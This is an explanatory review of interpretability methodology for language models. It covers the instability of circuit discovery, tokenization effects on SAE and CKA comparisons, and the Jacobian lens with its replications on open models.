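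The noise wasn't independent across features. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, while the averages for the three designs lay between 0.60 and 0.76. The five draws also came out in the same order on both models, so something must have raised or lowered the scores of all features in a draw together. A shared random seed may have picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 texts. The published averages and standard deviations imply that without this shift, the ICC for simulation on Pythia would still be poor, at about 0.12. The shift makes comparisons between papers risky even when each paper averages over hundreds of features.

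### Finding a circuit edge by edge

A circuit is a claim about several components at once. Researchers treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and whose edges carry one component's output to a later component. They then look for a small set of edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Even small models have thousands of edges, so a popular method, edge attribution patching, estimates their importance instead of testing each one:

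1. Write pairs of prompts that call for different answers. For agreement between subject and verb, a "clean" prompt might be "The book on the table" and its "corrupted" partner "The books on the table".
2. Choose a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.
3. Run both prompts and record the activation on every edge.
4. Multiply the change in each edge's activation by the gradient, which is how strongly the behaviour responds to a small change in that activation. If the activation changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the edge scores 0.6. This estimates what would happen if one swapped the activation on this edge alone.
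5. Average each edge's scores over all prompt pairs, keep the edges with the largest absolute values and remove those that lead nowhere.
6. Test the circuit by running the clean prompt with every other edge fixed at its corrupted activation.

Step 4 needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges there are. A more accurate variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

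The circuit is a statistical estimate because step 5 takes an average, and the cut-off can magnify small errors. Two edges with nearly equal scores may switch order when the prompts change, so that one enters the circuit and the other drops out.

### How much do circuits change?

Méloux and colleagues first computed the exact effect of swapping each edge in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its average. When they approximated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

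They then tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B with three tasks: subject–verb agreement, completing a span of years with a later year, and indirect object identification. The last uses prompts like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna". For each model and task, they repeated the whole circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. They also tried new prompts from the same generator and, for the last two tasks, paraphrased prompts.

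| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Shared edges, if circuits are equally large | Circuit and model disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | about 72% | 44% of prompts |
| New prompts | 0.79 | about 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | about 89% | 15% |

The bootstrap figure is well below the 0.8 that they tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. It is also much lower than the figure for new prompts, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. Something else, such as the number of prompts, may have differed between these experiments. The averages also hide that circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

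Some of the circuits were poor to begin with. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on indirect object identification, seven settings of the method produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, which gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of the prompts. The Jaccard index is also very sensitive with so few edges. Replacing one edge in a circuit of six lowers it from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71. The circuits also depended heavily on the settings. On the task with years, the circuit from one setting had an index of only 0.09 with the most typical of the seven circuits.

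### Resampling, rephrasing and single prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this instability has different causes, and that only some of it is a problem with the method. They define resampling variance as changes in the circuit when the prompts are a new sample of the same kind, and they reduce it by improving the edge scores.

EAP-IG scores an edge by multiplying an activation's total change by the average gradient. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path between two prompts and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the behaviour changed by 0.9, because the activation rose by 0.9 while the gradient was 1. The new method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change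 in that step, which gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9.

For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from CEAP overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, or more. They were also comparably faithful to the model, so CEAP didn't gain stability by picking irrelevant edges. A better estimator can therefore partly make up for a small sample.

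Rephrasing variance is the change in a circuit when the same task is worded differently. Researchers measured it by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts built from several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. A circuit averaged over all the templates would therefore depend on how many prompts came from each group, and adding more prompts in the same proportions would only give a more precise estimate of that mixture.

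This may not contradict the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets instead of circuits for single prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because a task can appear in countless templates. They also examined models trained to have few non-zero weights, hoping these would use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, which suggests that the models may reuse the same components for many purposes.

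Sample-wise variance is the variation in how well one circuit works across prompts. The usual score divides the circuit's change in behaviour by the full model's change and measures how far the result is from 1. If the model's behaviour changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the error is 20. If they change by 0.8 and 0.6, the error is only 0.25, although the gap is 0.2 in both cases. In the data, the largest errors tended to occur where the model's own change was close to zero, and the absolute gap was usually small there.

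Wu and colleagues therefore call this variance largely benign. But their analysis does show one real difference on prompts where the model's behaviour changes little. Importance is spread over more edges on these prompts, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. The absolute gap is small here partly because there was little behaviour to explain.

### An average over two prompt orders

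Averages can also make an effect look more general than it is. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, gives an example from indirect object identification. The answer is the first name in ABBA prompts, such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", and the second name in BABA prompts, which begin "After Tom and Anna". An SAE feature seemed important when the researchers averaged over all prompts, but its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts.

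For example, if removing a feature lowers the model's score by 0.8 on BABA prompts and by nothing on ABBA prompts, the average drop over equal numbers of both is 0.4, which describes neither group. A bootstrap over a large set of such prompts would still give a narrow interval around 0.4.

The note also describes steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its answers. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect rose smoothly as they made the vector stronger. But for a significant fraction of the questions, the vector pushed the answer the wrong way.

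In the discussion below the note, its author recommends reporting the variance across prompts alongside the average. You can't tell from a high variance which prompts differ, and trying many splits until one looks interesting would produce false discoveries. The split between ABBA and BABA was known in advance, so anyone could have checked it.

### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple copying task to test whether two circuits that share few edges show that the model works in two different ways. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words in which the first few words later reappear, and must predict the word that followed them the first time. Four versions of the task each use words from a different frequency band, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth mixes all four bands.

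The researchers searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. They ran it on five Pythia models, using five versions of the task and three sets of prompts per version, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for the same version overlapped slightly more than circuits for different versions, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model.

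The researchers then tested what the differing edges do by starting with the edges shared by the circuits for all five versions and adding those found for only one band. If the extra edges handled rare words, for instance, they should have helped with rare words much more than with common ones.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy gained on own band | Accuracy gained on other bands |
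| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The extra edges helped nearly as much on the other bands. They weren't essential either, because in all models above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five versions recovered practically all of the full circuit's accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. But circuits found with one set of prompts worked about as well on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several interchangeable routes for the same computation, and that small differences between prompts determine which ones the search keeps.

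To check that their procedure could detect a difference, they also trained small models on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct tests had shown that the rules relied on different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. A check with EAP-IG on the copying task also found no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying.

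A loose test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. For the connections shared by all five versions in Pythia-1.4B, testing this way raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

These results weaken the case for template-specific mechanisms, which Wu and colleagues infer mainly from low overlap, but they don't refute it. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were but not the structure of the prompts, and none of their comparisons came close to the near-zero overlap between the two groups of templates. Wu and colleagues also describe one case in which they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Running each template's circuit on the prompts of every other template would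 show how often that happens.

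## How does tokenization change the result?

L0, CKA and variance explained are all computed over tokens, but most model families have their own tokenizer and so split the same passage differently.

### Per token, per word or per passage

Suppose model A splits a 15-word passage into 20 tokens and model B splits it into 30. A's SAE has 60 active features per token and B's has 45, so features fire 20 × 60 = 1,200 times in A and 30 × 45 = 1,350 times in B. Suppose also that 700 different features fire at least once in A but only 600 in B, because the pieces of a word often activate the same features.

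| Measure | Model A | Model B | Sparser model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active features per token | 60 | 45 | B |
| Firings per word | 80 | 90 | A |
| Different features in the passage | 700 | 600 | B |

All three counts are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the number of features active at one position, the second is the number of firings it takes to process a given amount of text, and the third is the number of explanations someone would have to read to understand the passage.

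Sample sizes in tokens are just as hard to compare. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models, identical except for their tokenizers, on about 100 billion tokens each. That was about 100 GB of text with ByT5's tokenizer, which splits text into single bytes, but 278 GB with Comma's and 471 GB with Gemma-2's. If a feature goes 10 million tokens without activating on their mix of five languages, those tokens therefore cover about 70% more text with Gemma-2's tokenizer than with Comma's.

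Prediction error per token also depends on the tokenizer. At these ratios, a rise of 0.10 nats per token is 0.021 nats per byte with Gemma-2's tokenizer and 0.036 with Comma's. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring models in bits per byte, and one could report L0 per byte too.

### Numbers, code and other languages

The number of tokens per word also varies within a probe set. Altıntaş and colleagues note that GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7", while others make each digit a separate token. Tokenizers also differ in how they treat repeated spaces, which are common in code. A table of numbers or an indented program can therefore take up a much larger share of the rows for one model than for another.

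The number of tokens per word also varies by language. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, report 1.19 tokens per word for Hausa and 1.62 for Amharic with a standard tokenizer (byte-pair encoding, or BPE) trained for each language. The tokenizer of XLM-R, a multilingual model, produces 2.20 for Amharic. If one language takes 1.2 tokens per word and another takes 2.2, a probe set with equally many words of each will have 65% of its tokens in the second language, which will then get 65% of the weight in every per-token average.

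SAE features partly reflect the tokenizer. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) estimates that 35% to 45% of the features in a popular set of SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. With another tokenizer, different tokens would be common, so some of the features would probably change even if the model had learned the same things about the language.

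### Leaving out the first position

Researchers often average a text's activations into a single vector. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, did this for pairs of words and got a cosine similarity of nearly 1.000 for almost any pair, even random ones. The cause was a massive activation at an early token. If that activation has length 1,000 and always points the same way, and the other tokens' activations add up to unrelated vectors of length 20, the cosine is 1,000²/(1,000² + 20²), or 0.9996.

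The paper therefore leaves out special tokens and, for models that process text from left to right, the first position. Llama's and Gemma's tokenizers normally put a beginning-of-text marker in the first position, so dropping that position removes no text. Qwen's tokenizer adds no marker, so its first position holds a real word or part of one. Dropping only special tokens would therefore leave Qwen's massive activation in the data. Dropping the first position for every model would exclude a piece of text for Qwen that is kept for Llama. Dropping the whole first word for both models, along with any marker, solves this.

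Even then, some models keep their massive activations at the first full stop or line break.

### Matching the rows of two models

CKA requires the rows from both models to represent the same items in the same order. If tokenization gives one model 20 rows for a passage and the other 30, the researcher has to decide what a row should represent before computing CKA.

Many studies keep only the activation at the last token of each text. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is the only position that can draw on the whole text, and keeping one row per text also avoids correlated tokens. But the result then depends on how the texts end. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models on 2,048 web texts by checking whether each text had the same ten nearest neighbours in both models. For one example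 text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten, and many of these neighbours ended with some version of "Follow _ on Twitter". Later layers of the two models agreed on six completely different neighbours, among which the researchers found no such superficial link.

CKA is very sensitive to a shared property such as the type of ending. Suppose the type of ending accounts for 20% of the variance in both models, and the other 80% is unrelated between them and spread evenly over 100 dimensions. Even with unlimited data, CKA is then 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.8²/100), or 0.86. The tokenizer can also change where a text ends. If a researcher cuts every text after 512 tokens, the two models stop at different words, so it is better to cut at the same character.

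Averaging over a text cancels much of what is specific to single tokens and keeps what the whole document shares. With an ICC of 0.05, documents account for 5% of the variance between single tokens, but for 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95/512), or 96%, of the variance between averages over 512 tokens. CKA on averages therefore mostly measures how similarly two models arrange documents, and it can be high even if they represent individual words differently.

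If the average includes the first position, it also reflects the text's length. A first activation with a norm of 1,000 contributes 20 to the average for a 50-token text and 10 for a 100-token text, and this gap can exceed every other difference between the two averages. Texts that are long under one tokenizer are usually long under another, so two models could get a high CKA largely because both sets of averages reflect length.

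Matching activations by word or character keeps more detail, but a tokenizer may split a word into several pieces. In a left-to-right model, the activation at the first piece can't reflect the rest of the word. The last piece is the fairer choice because by then both models have read the same characters. Matching by character is riskier. If every character gets its token's activation, a five-letter token becomes five identical rows, which inflate even debiased CKA.

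Two studies show how much results can depend on how word pieces are handled. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, for example splitting "airport" into "air" and "port". They checked which of the 500 original words had the Jacobian-lens direction most similar to a representation of the split word. The first piece's direction matched the right word in 29% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, and the average of both pieces' directions did so in 23% to 67%. A representation taken from the text after the word matched the right word in at least 98% of cases.

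Antall and Saha trained small models to find names in Amharic news, representing each word by either its first token or the average of its tokens. Averaging raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, by 2.0 to 13.4 points. It also reversed the study's main comparison, between BPE and tokenizers designed around Amharic word roots. The root-based tokenizers scored 0.5 to 2.5 points below BPE with first tokens, but 7.1 to 9.1 points above it with averages.

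In a second, newly coded implementation, averaging still helped every small model, but only by 2.7 to 4.7 points. In two large pretrained models, it changed the result by less than one point. Antall and Saha offer an explanation. If the noise in each of a word's *m* pieces has variance σ², and the noise in different pieces has correlation *r*, averaging reduces the variance by σ²(1 − *r*)(*m* − 1)/*m*. For three pieces, that is two-thirds of the variance if *r* is 0 but only 3% if *r* is 0.95. Pretraining probably makes the pieces more alike. But their pretrained models read in both directions, so the first piece may still be a poor choice in a left-to-right model.

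The simplest solution is to use only words that are a single token in every model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) repeated its comparison of models across word frequencies with this restriction and got consistent results. But the restriction changes the population of words being tested, since it removes most rare words and long numbers, and much non-English text.

### What recent comparisons found

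An informal forum study ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile through six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. It used debiased CKA to compare nine layers of one model with nine of another. In each of four pairs of models from different families, the highest CKA value was between 0.18 and 0.22 and the average was between 0.05 and 0.11. None of 500 shuffles reached the observed values, so the similarity is weak but not due to chance.

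Two Llama models reached 0.91, while the average was 0.61. They share a tokenizer, and the 0.91 came from their first layers, where activations depend mostly on which token is present. But Meta derived both models from the same larger one, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the tokenizer. The write-up doesn't specify which token's activation was used for each prompt or whether first positions were left out.

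Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison is much smaller, with 24 pairs of concepts. For Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, CKA was about 0.01 in the middle layers of the trained models and 0.81 in untrained copies with random weights. The paper attributes the low score to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models. Small-sample bias could explain the high score in the untrained copies. If the paper used ordinary CKA on these 48 concepts, unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 200 would score 0.81, and layers dominated by one direction would score about 0.02. A nearest-neighbour measure gave the expected order, with the trained models scoring higher (0.18 to 0.30) than the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06).

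*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares models using individual words, so it doesn't need to match texts. For each word, it uses the Jacobian lens to find the direction at a given layer that most promotes that word in the output, then tests whether these directions are arranged similarly in two models. The study sampled 1,456 words from 13,369 common English words that are single tokens in all five tokenizers. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, similarity (debiased CKA) rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers.

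Part of this agreement could come from the output matrix, which holds one vector per token and converts the last activation into scores for the next token. It could also come from statistics of the training text, such as which words occur together. Murphy and Brostow tested both:

| What they compared in late layers | Debiased CKA |
| --- | --- |
| Word directions from the lens | 0.78 |
| Output matrix alone | 0.64 |
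| Trained output matrix, with random weights in all layers | 0.57 |
| Word directions, after regressing out the output matrix | 0.54 |
| Word directions, after regressing out word co-occurrence | 0.72 |
| Word directions, with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

A pair of models whose layers have learned nothing would therefore score 0.57, so that is a more useful baseline than zero, and the trained layers add 0.21 to it. The co-occurrence control is less conclusive because it relies on Wikipedia text and a standard set of word vectors, which capture only some of what the models' training texts have in common.

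The probe set was small, but this doesn't seem to have affected the result. The researchers estimated most lenses from 256 passages of 128 tokens each, about 33,000 tokens in total. Lenses estimated from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly (rank correlations of 0.98 to 1.00), and using a different corpus changed the alignment by at most 0.02 in the one model they checked. The choice of words is a bigger limitation because it excludes names, numbers and other languages, which tokenizers treat most differently.

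Murphy and Brostow also measured ordinary activations and found a CKA of 0.76 in late layers, far above the forum study's 0.2. Each of their rows represents one word, averaged over snippets that end with it, while the forum study's rows came from individual prompts. Their models were also larger on average. It's unclear which difference matters more, but the choice of rows could plausibly account for much of the gap.

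### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

Few experiments isolate the tokenizer, and most of those measure model performance. Altıntaş and colleagues tested how typos and unusual formatting affect their 14 models. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 tokenizers while holding the architecture, corpus and number of training tokens fixed. The choice of tokenizer affected performance in every language, especially in those with little training data.

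In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models learned to add six-digit numbers. When the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, the model developed periodic number representations, and a probing classifier could read the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from them. Neither result appeared when the tokenizer turned most six-digit numbers into single tokens.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) varies the tokenization of the input and the output separately, with five training runs for each of four combinations. Its probing classifiers read the activation at the equals sign, just before the answer. If the answer was a single token, the last layer encoded all three of its digits. If the model wrote one digit at a time, the last layer encoded only the first digit it had to write. The second model didn't have to output the other digits yet, but someone who looked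 only at this position might mistake their absence for a failure to work out the answer.

No one seems to have published the equivalent test for L0, variance explained or CKA on ordinary text. A good starting point would be to run the same documents, cut at the same character, through all the TokSuite models and train an SAE for each model on the same text. A researcher could then compare L0 per token with L0 per byte to see how much of a difference comes from the unit alone. For CKA, the rows could be activations at the ends of words, with one word per document.

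The experiment would also need several training runs per tokenizer. Suppose two models with different tokenizers have a CKA of 0.6. If two runs with the same tokenizer also have a CKA of 0.6, the tokenizer makes no visible difference. If they have a CKA of 0.8, that would suggest it does. The existing models can't provide this baseline because there is only one per tokenizer and they all start from shared initial weights. They were also trained on different amounts of text, although Altıntaş and colleagues trained four more models on equal amounts.

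An easier test would keep one model and split the same words into tokens in different ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) splits each of 1,000 common English words in 50 random ways and measures how far the last token's activation moves from its usual position. But models rarely see such splits in ordinary training, so this method would probably overstate the effect of a tokenizer that a model was trained with.

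## What happened when the Jacobian lens was tried on other models?

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates an intermediate activation into words. They also reported several numbers about the internal structure of their Claude models. Others then tried the lens on open models. The core claims held up fairly well on a model with 27 billion parameters. An attempt on GPT-2 failed, though probably not for lack of text.

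### How the lens works

The older logit lens reads an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. This works best near the end of a model, because earlier layers encode information differently. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with one matrix per layer:

**J**ₗ = E[∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(*l*, *t*)]

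Here **h**(*l*, *t*) is the activation at layer *l* and position *t*, and **h**(final, *t*′) is the final activation at the same or a later position. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that shows how much each dimension of the final activation changes when each dimension of the earlier one changes slightly. E is the average over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles training data. Averaging is meant to keep what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say and remove what is specific to one prompt.

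The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by **J**ₗ, then applies the model's final normalization and output matrix **W** to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If **J**ₗ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. Each row of **WJ**ₗ is the J-lens vector of one token.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these vectors reveal a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small shared store that many processes can read. Much of their evidence comes from interventions. In one, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When they swapped the Soccer vector for the Rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby".

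### Three structural numbers

They also measured the structure of this workspace. Three of their results are easy to confuse with each other or with a fourth, so it helps to look at what they sampled for each:

| Measurement | What they sampled | Compared with random directions? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity between layers (CKA) | One J-lens vector per vocabulary token | No | Three blocks of layers |
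| Vectors active at once | Activations at token positions | Yes | Median of about 25 |
| Share of activation variance | Activations at token positions, in five layers | Yes | At most 10% above the control |
| Share of concept-vector variance | One vector per concept and layer | No | Median of 6–7% |

The CKA heatmap compares the J-lens vectors of different layers. Its items are vocabulary tokens rather than texts, as in Gong and colleagues' heatmaps. It shows an early block covering about the first third of the layers, a long middle block and a small late block. Only the middle block is supposed to act as a workspace. If the comparison uses the full vocabulary, small-sample bias is not a concern, because unrelated layers would score at most about 0.03 with 150,000 tokens and 5,000 dimensions.

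Gurnee and colleagues caution that in some models the transitions are more gradual and the blocks contain sub-blocks. They also note that showing only 25 evenly spaced layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

Four other measures change at about the same depths, but they also come from the lens, so the researchers ran a test that doesn't use it. They blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped between them. This supports a boundary about a third of the way in, but it isn't evidence for the other boundary or for a total of three blocks.

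To count the active vectors, they rebuild each activation as a sum of J-lens vectors with positive weights, adding one vector at a time. They do the same with an equally large set of random directions. The count is the number of J-lens vectors added before the next one would reduce the error less than the next random direction. For example, if the 25th J-lens vector removes 0.12% of the error and the 25th random direction removes 0.10%, but the 26th J-lens vector removes only 0.09%, less than the 26th random direction, the count is 25.

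This control matters because the method can choose from a whole vocabulary. In a model with 5,000 dimensions, the best 25 of 150,000 random directions, one for each vocabulary token, would explain about 7% of an arbitrary vector by chance. But the count may not be very precise, because if both curves are nearly flat where they cross, a slightly different control or set of texts could move the crossing by several vectors. Gurnee and colleagues report that the count varies between contexts.

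It also counts vectors rather than ideas, and several vectors can express one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the top 25 of the readout in at least one workspace layer, and only one or two appeared there in any single layer.

To measure the share of variance explained, they set the number of vectors to each layer's median count. The chosen J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activation variance than the random directions did.

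The 6–7% figure describes different vectors. To build them, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best 16 J-lens vectors explained a median of 6–7% of the resulting vectors. This figure has no random control. In the example model above, the best 16 random directions would explain about 5%, so much of the 6–7% could be due to chance. The chance level falls as models get wider, and Anthropic hasn't published the width of Sonnet 4.5.

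However, the small component does affect the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another along this component alone, the new concept entered the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials. When they used the much larger remainder instead, scaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials.

### Does a workspace have to explain little variance?

Gurnee and colleagues treat the low share of activation variance as a sign of limited capacity, which global workspace theory predicts. But the lens doesn't select directions by their variance, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show. How strongly the average Jacobian responds to a direction is the product of three factors:

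- how much a small change along the direction affects the final activations,
- how consistent this effect is across later positions, and
- how consistent it is across texts.

A direction selected using the average Jacobian can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. For example, suppose an activation has two dimensions and the later layers use only the first. The average Jacobian then picks out the first dimension, however much it varies. If the first dimension has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 99, the selected direction explains 1% of the total. If the variances are swapped, it explains 99%.

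The theory is consistent with the J-lens vectors explaining 10% of the variance, but it would also have been consistent with 1% or 60%. The 10% figure comes from particular models and texts, and has to be measured again for others. Massive activations could also change it. If the J-lens vectors explain 20% of the variance of ordinary tokens but none of the variance of the outliers, and the outliers double the total variance, the share drops to 10%.

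Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers with two layers and 128 dimensions, trained on artificial sequences. The proof about variance doesn't depend on those tests, but it's less clear how well the three factors predict what the lens finds in a large model.

### Why ten prompts can be enough

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues vary the number of prompts used to fit the lens from 1 to 1,000. They test each version on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out an unstated word, such as "Mars" on the way to "red". With as few as 10 prompts, the J-lens outperforms both the logit lens and the tuned lens (a linear map trained to predict the model's output). Adding more prompts improves it modestly. Restricting the kind of text or leaving out the first few tokens doesn't help meaningfully.

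The J-lens needs fewer prompts than finding the principal components of a wide layer, for which ten would be far too few. A single pair of positions yields a complete matrix, and a 128-token prompt contains 8,256 pairs. More prompts mainly reduce the noise.

Suppose a direction's effect on the output has two parts: one of length 1 that is the same for every prompt, and an unrelated one of length 2 that differs for each prompt. After averaging over *n* independent prompts, the second part has a length of about 2/√*n*, which is 0.63 for 10 prompts, 0.40 for 25 and 0.06 for 1,000. With the noise that remains at 10 or 25 prompts, a strongly represented word can still rank first, but finer structure may be distorted.

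The appendix tests whether the lens finds the right words and whether its vectors affect the output. It doesn't show how the CKA blocks, the count of 25 or the share of variance depend on the number of prompts. The heatmap could be more sensitive to that number because every layer's lens comes from the same prompts, so the noise in neighbouring layers will be related and could make the layers look more similar than they are. Fitting two lenses on separate sets of prompts and comparing each layer of one with each layer of the other could avoid this.

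The choice of positions within each text can matter as well. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how strongly each position in Qwen3-8B affects each later one. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total effect, so 8,256 pairs are worth far fewer than they seem. They then fitted several lenses on the same 200 texts and counted how many combinations of layer and position had the unstated word in the top ten:

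| Pairs of positions kept | Average count |
| --- | --- |
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |

Using more text does not remove every error. The lens replaces all later layers with a linear map, and Yan and colleagues found that this approximation is worst in early layers. This matters for the claim that the workspace begins a third of the way through the model, since Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that earlier layers may contain verbalizable content that the lens fails to read.

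### The replication on Qwen

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the work before publication. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) also describes his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted their lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, mainly from the Pile, and skipped the first four tokens because their activations had unusually large norms.

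| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping the concept that the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| CKA heatmap | Similar blocks, but less clean |
| Unstated words: multilingual prompts, typos | Replicated |
| Unstated words: associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
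| Unstated words: two-step factual recall | Some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better |
| Unstated words: poetry, arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate, namely that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He suspects that the poetry and arithmetic tests failed because the team made a mistake or because Qwen is less capable. The team had to write new test questions, and he thinks the ones for two-step recall were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. Repeating the failed tests with 1,000 prompts would show whether noise in the lens contributed.

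Nanda is less sure about the finer claims, including the workspace's structure. He suspects that some of the evidence has explanations he hasn't thought of or won't generalize to other models. His own heatmap, for example, seemed to show four or five bands, with two or three overlapping bands making up the workspace. The difference could come from the model, the smaller number of prompts or the choice of layers. It also fits the original caveat about sub-blocks. Nanda judged the bands by eye, so another reader might count them differently.

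His remark that the lens "seems to work well with 10 prompts of 128 tokens" is about compute. Fitting takes one backward pass per dimension for each prompt, so using 10 prompts instead of 1,000 cuts the compute by a factor of 100. He bases the remark on Gurnee and colleagues' appendix, so it isn't independent confirmation. His team also fitted a lens for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on only four prompts. That lens did reasonably well, but they didn't check it thoroughly.

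### Heatmaps from other open models

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the lens to models that process both images and text. They drew heatmaps for nine such models from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the early layers resemble each other and the later ones become more distinct. In the Gemma models, similarity stays high across much of the depth, so the regions are harder to tell apart.

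Gemma 3 also stands out in Murphy and Brostow's comparison of J-lens vectors between models. In late layers, its vectors are the least similar to those of other families, whatever the model size. Murphy and Brostow fitted their lenses on text alone, so the images that Huang and Wang used probably don't explain why Gemma is different.

The position of the middle region varies too. It starts about a third of the way into Sonnet 4.5, but the bands Gong and colleagues chose start earlier in Llama-3.1-8B and later in Llama-3.3-70B. A distinct middle region is common, but its boundaries in one model don't apply to another.

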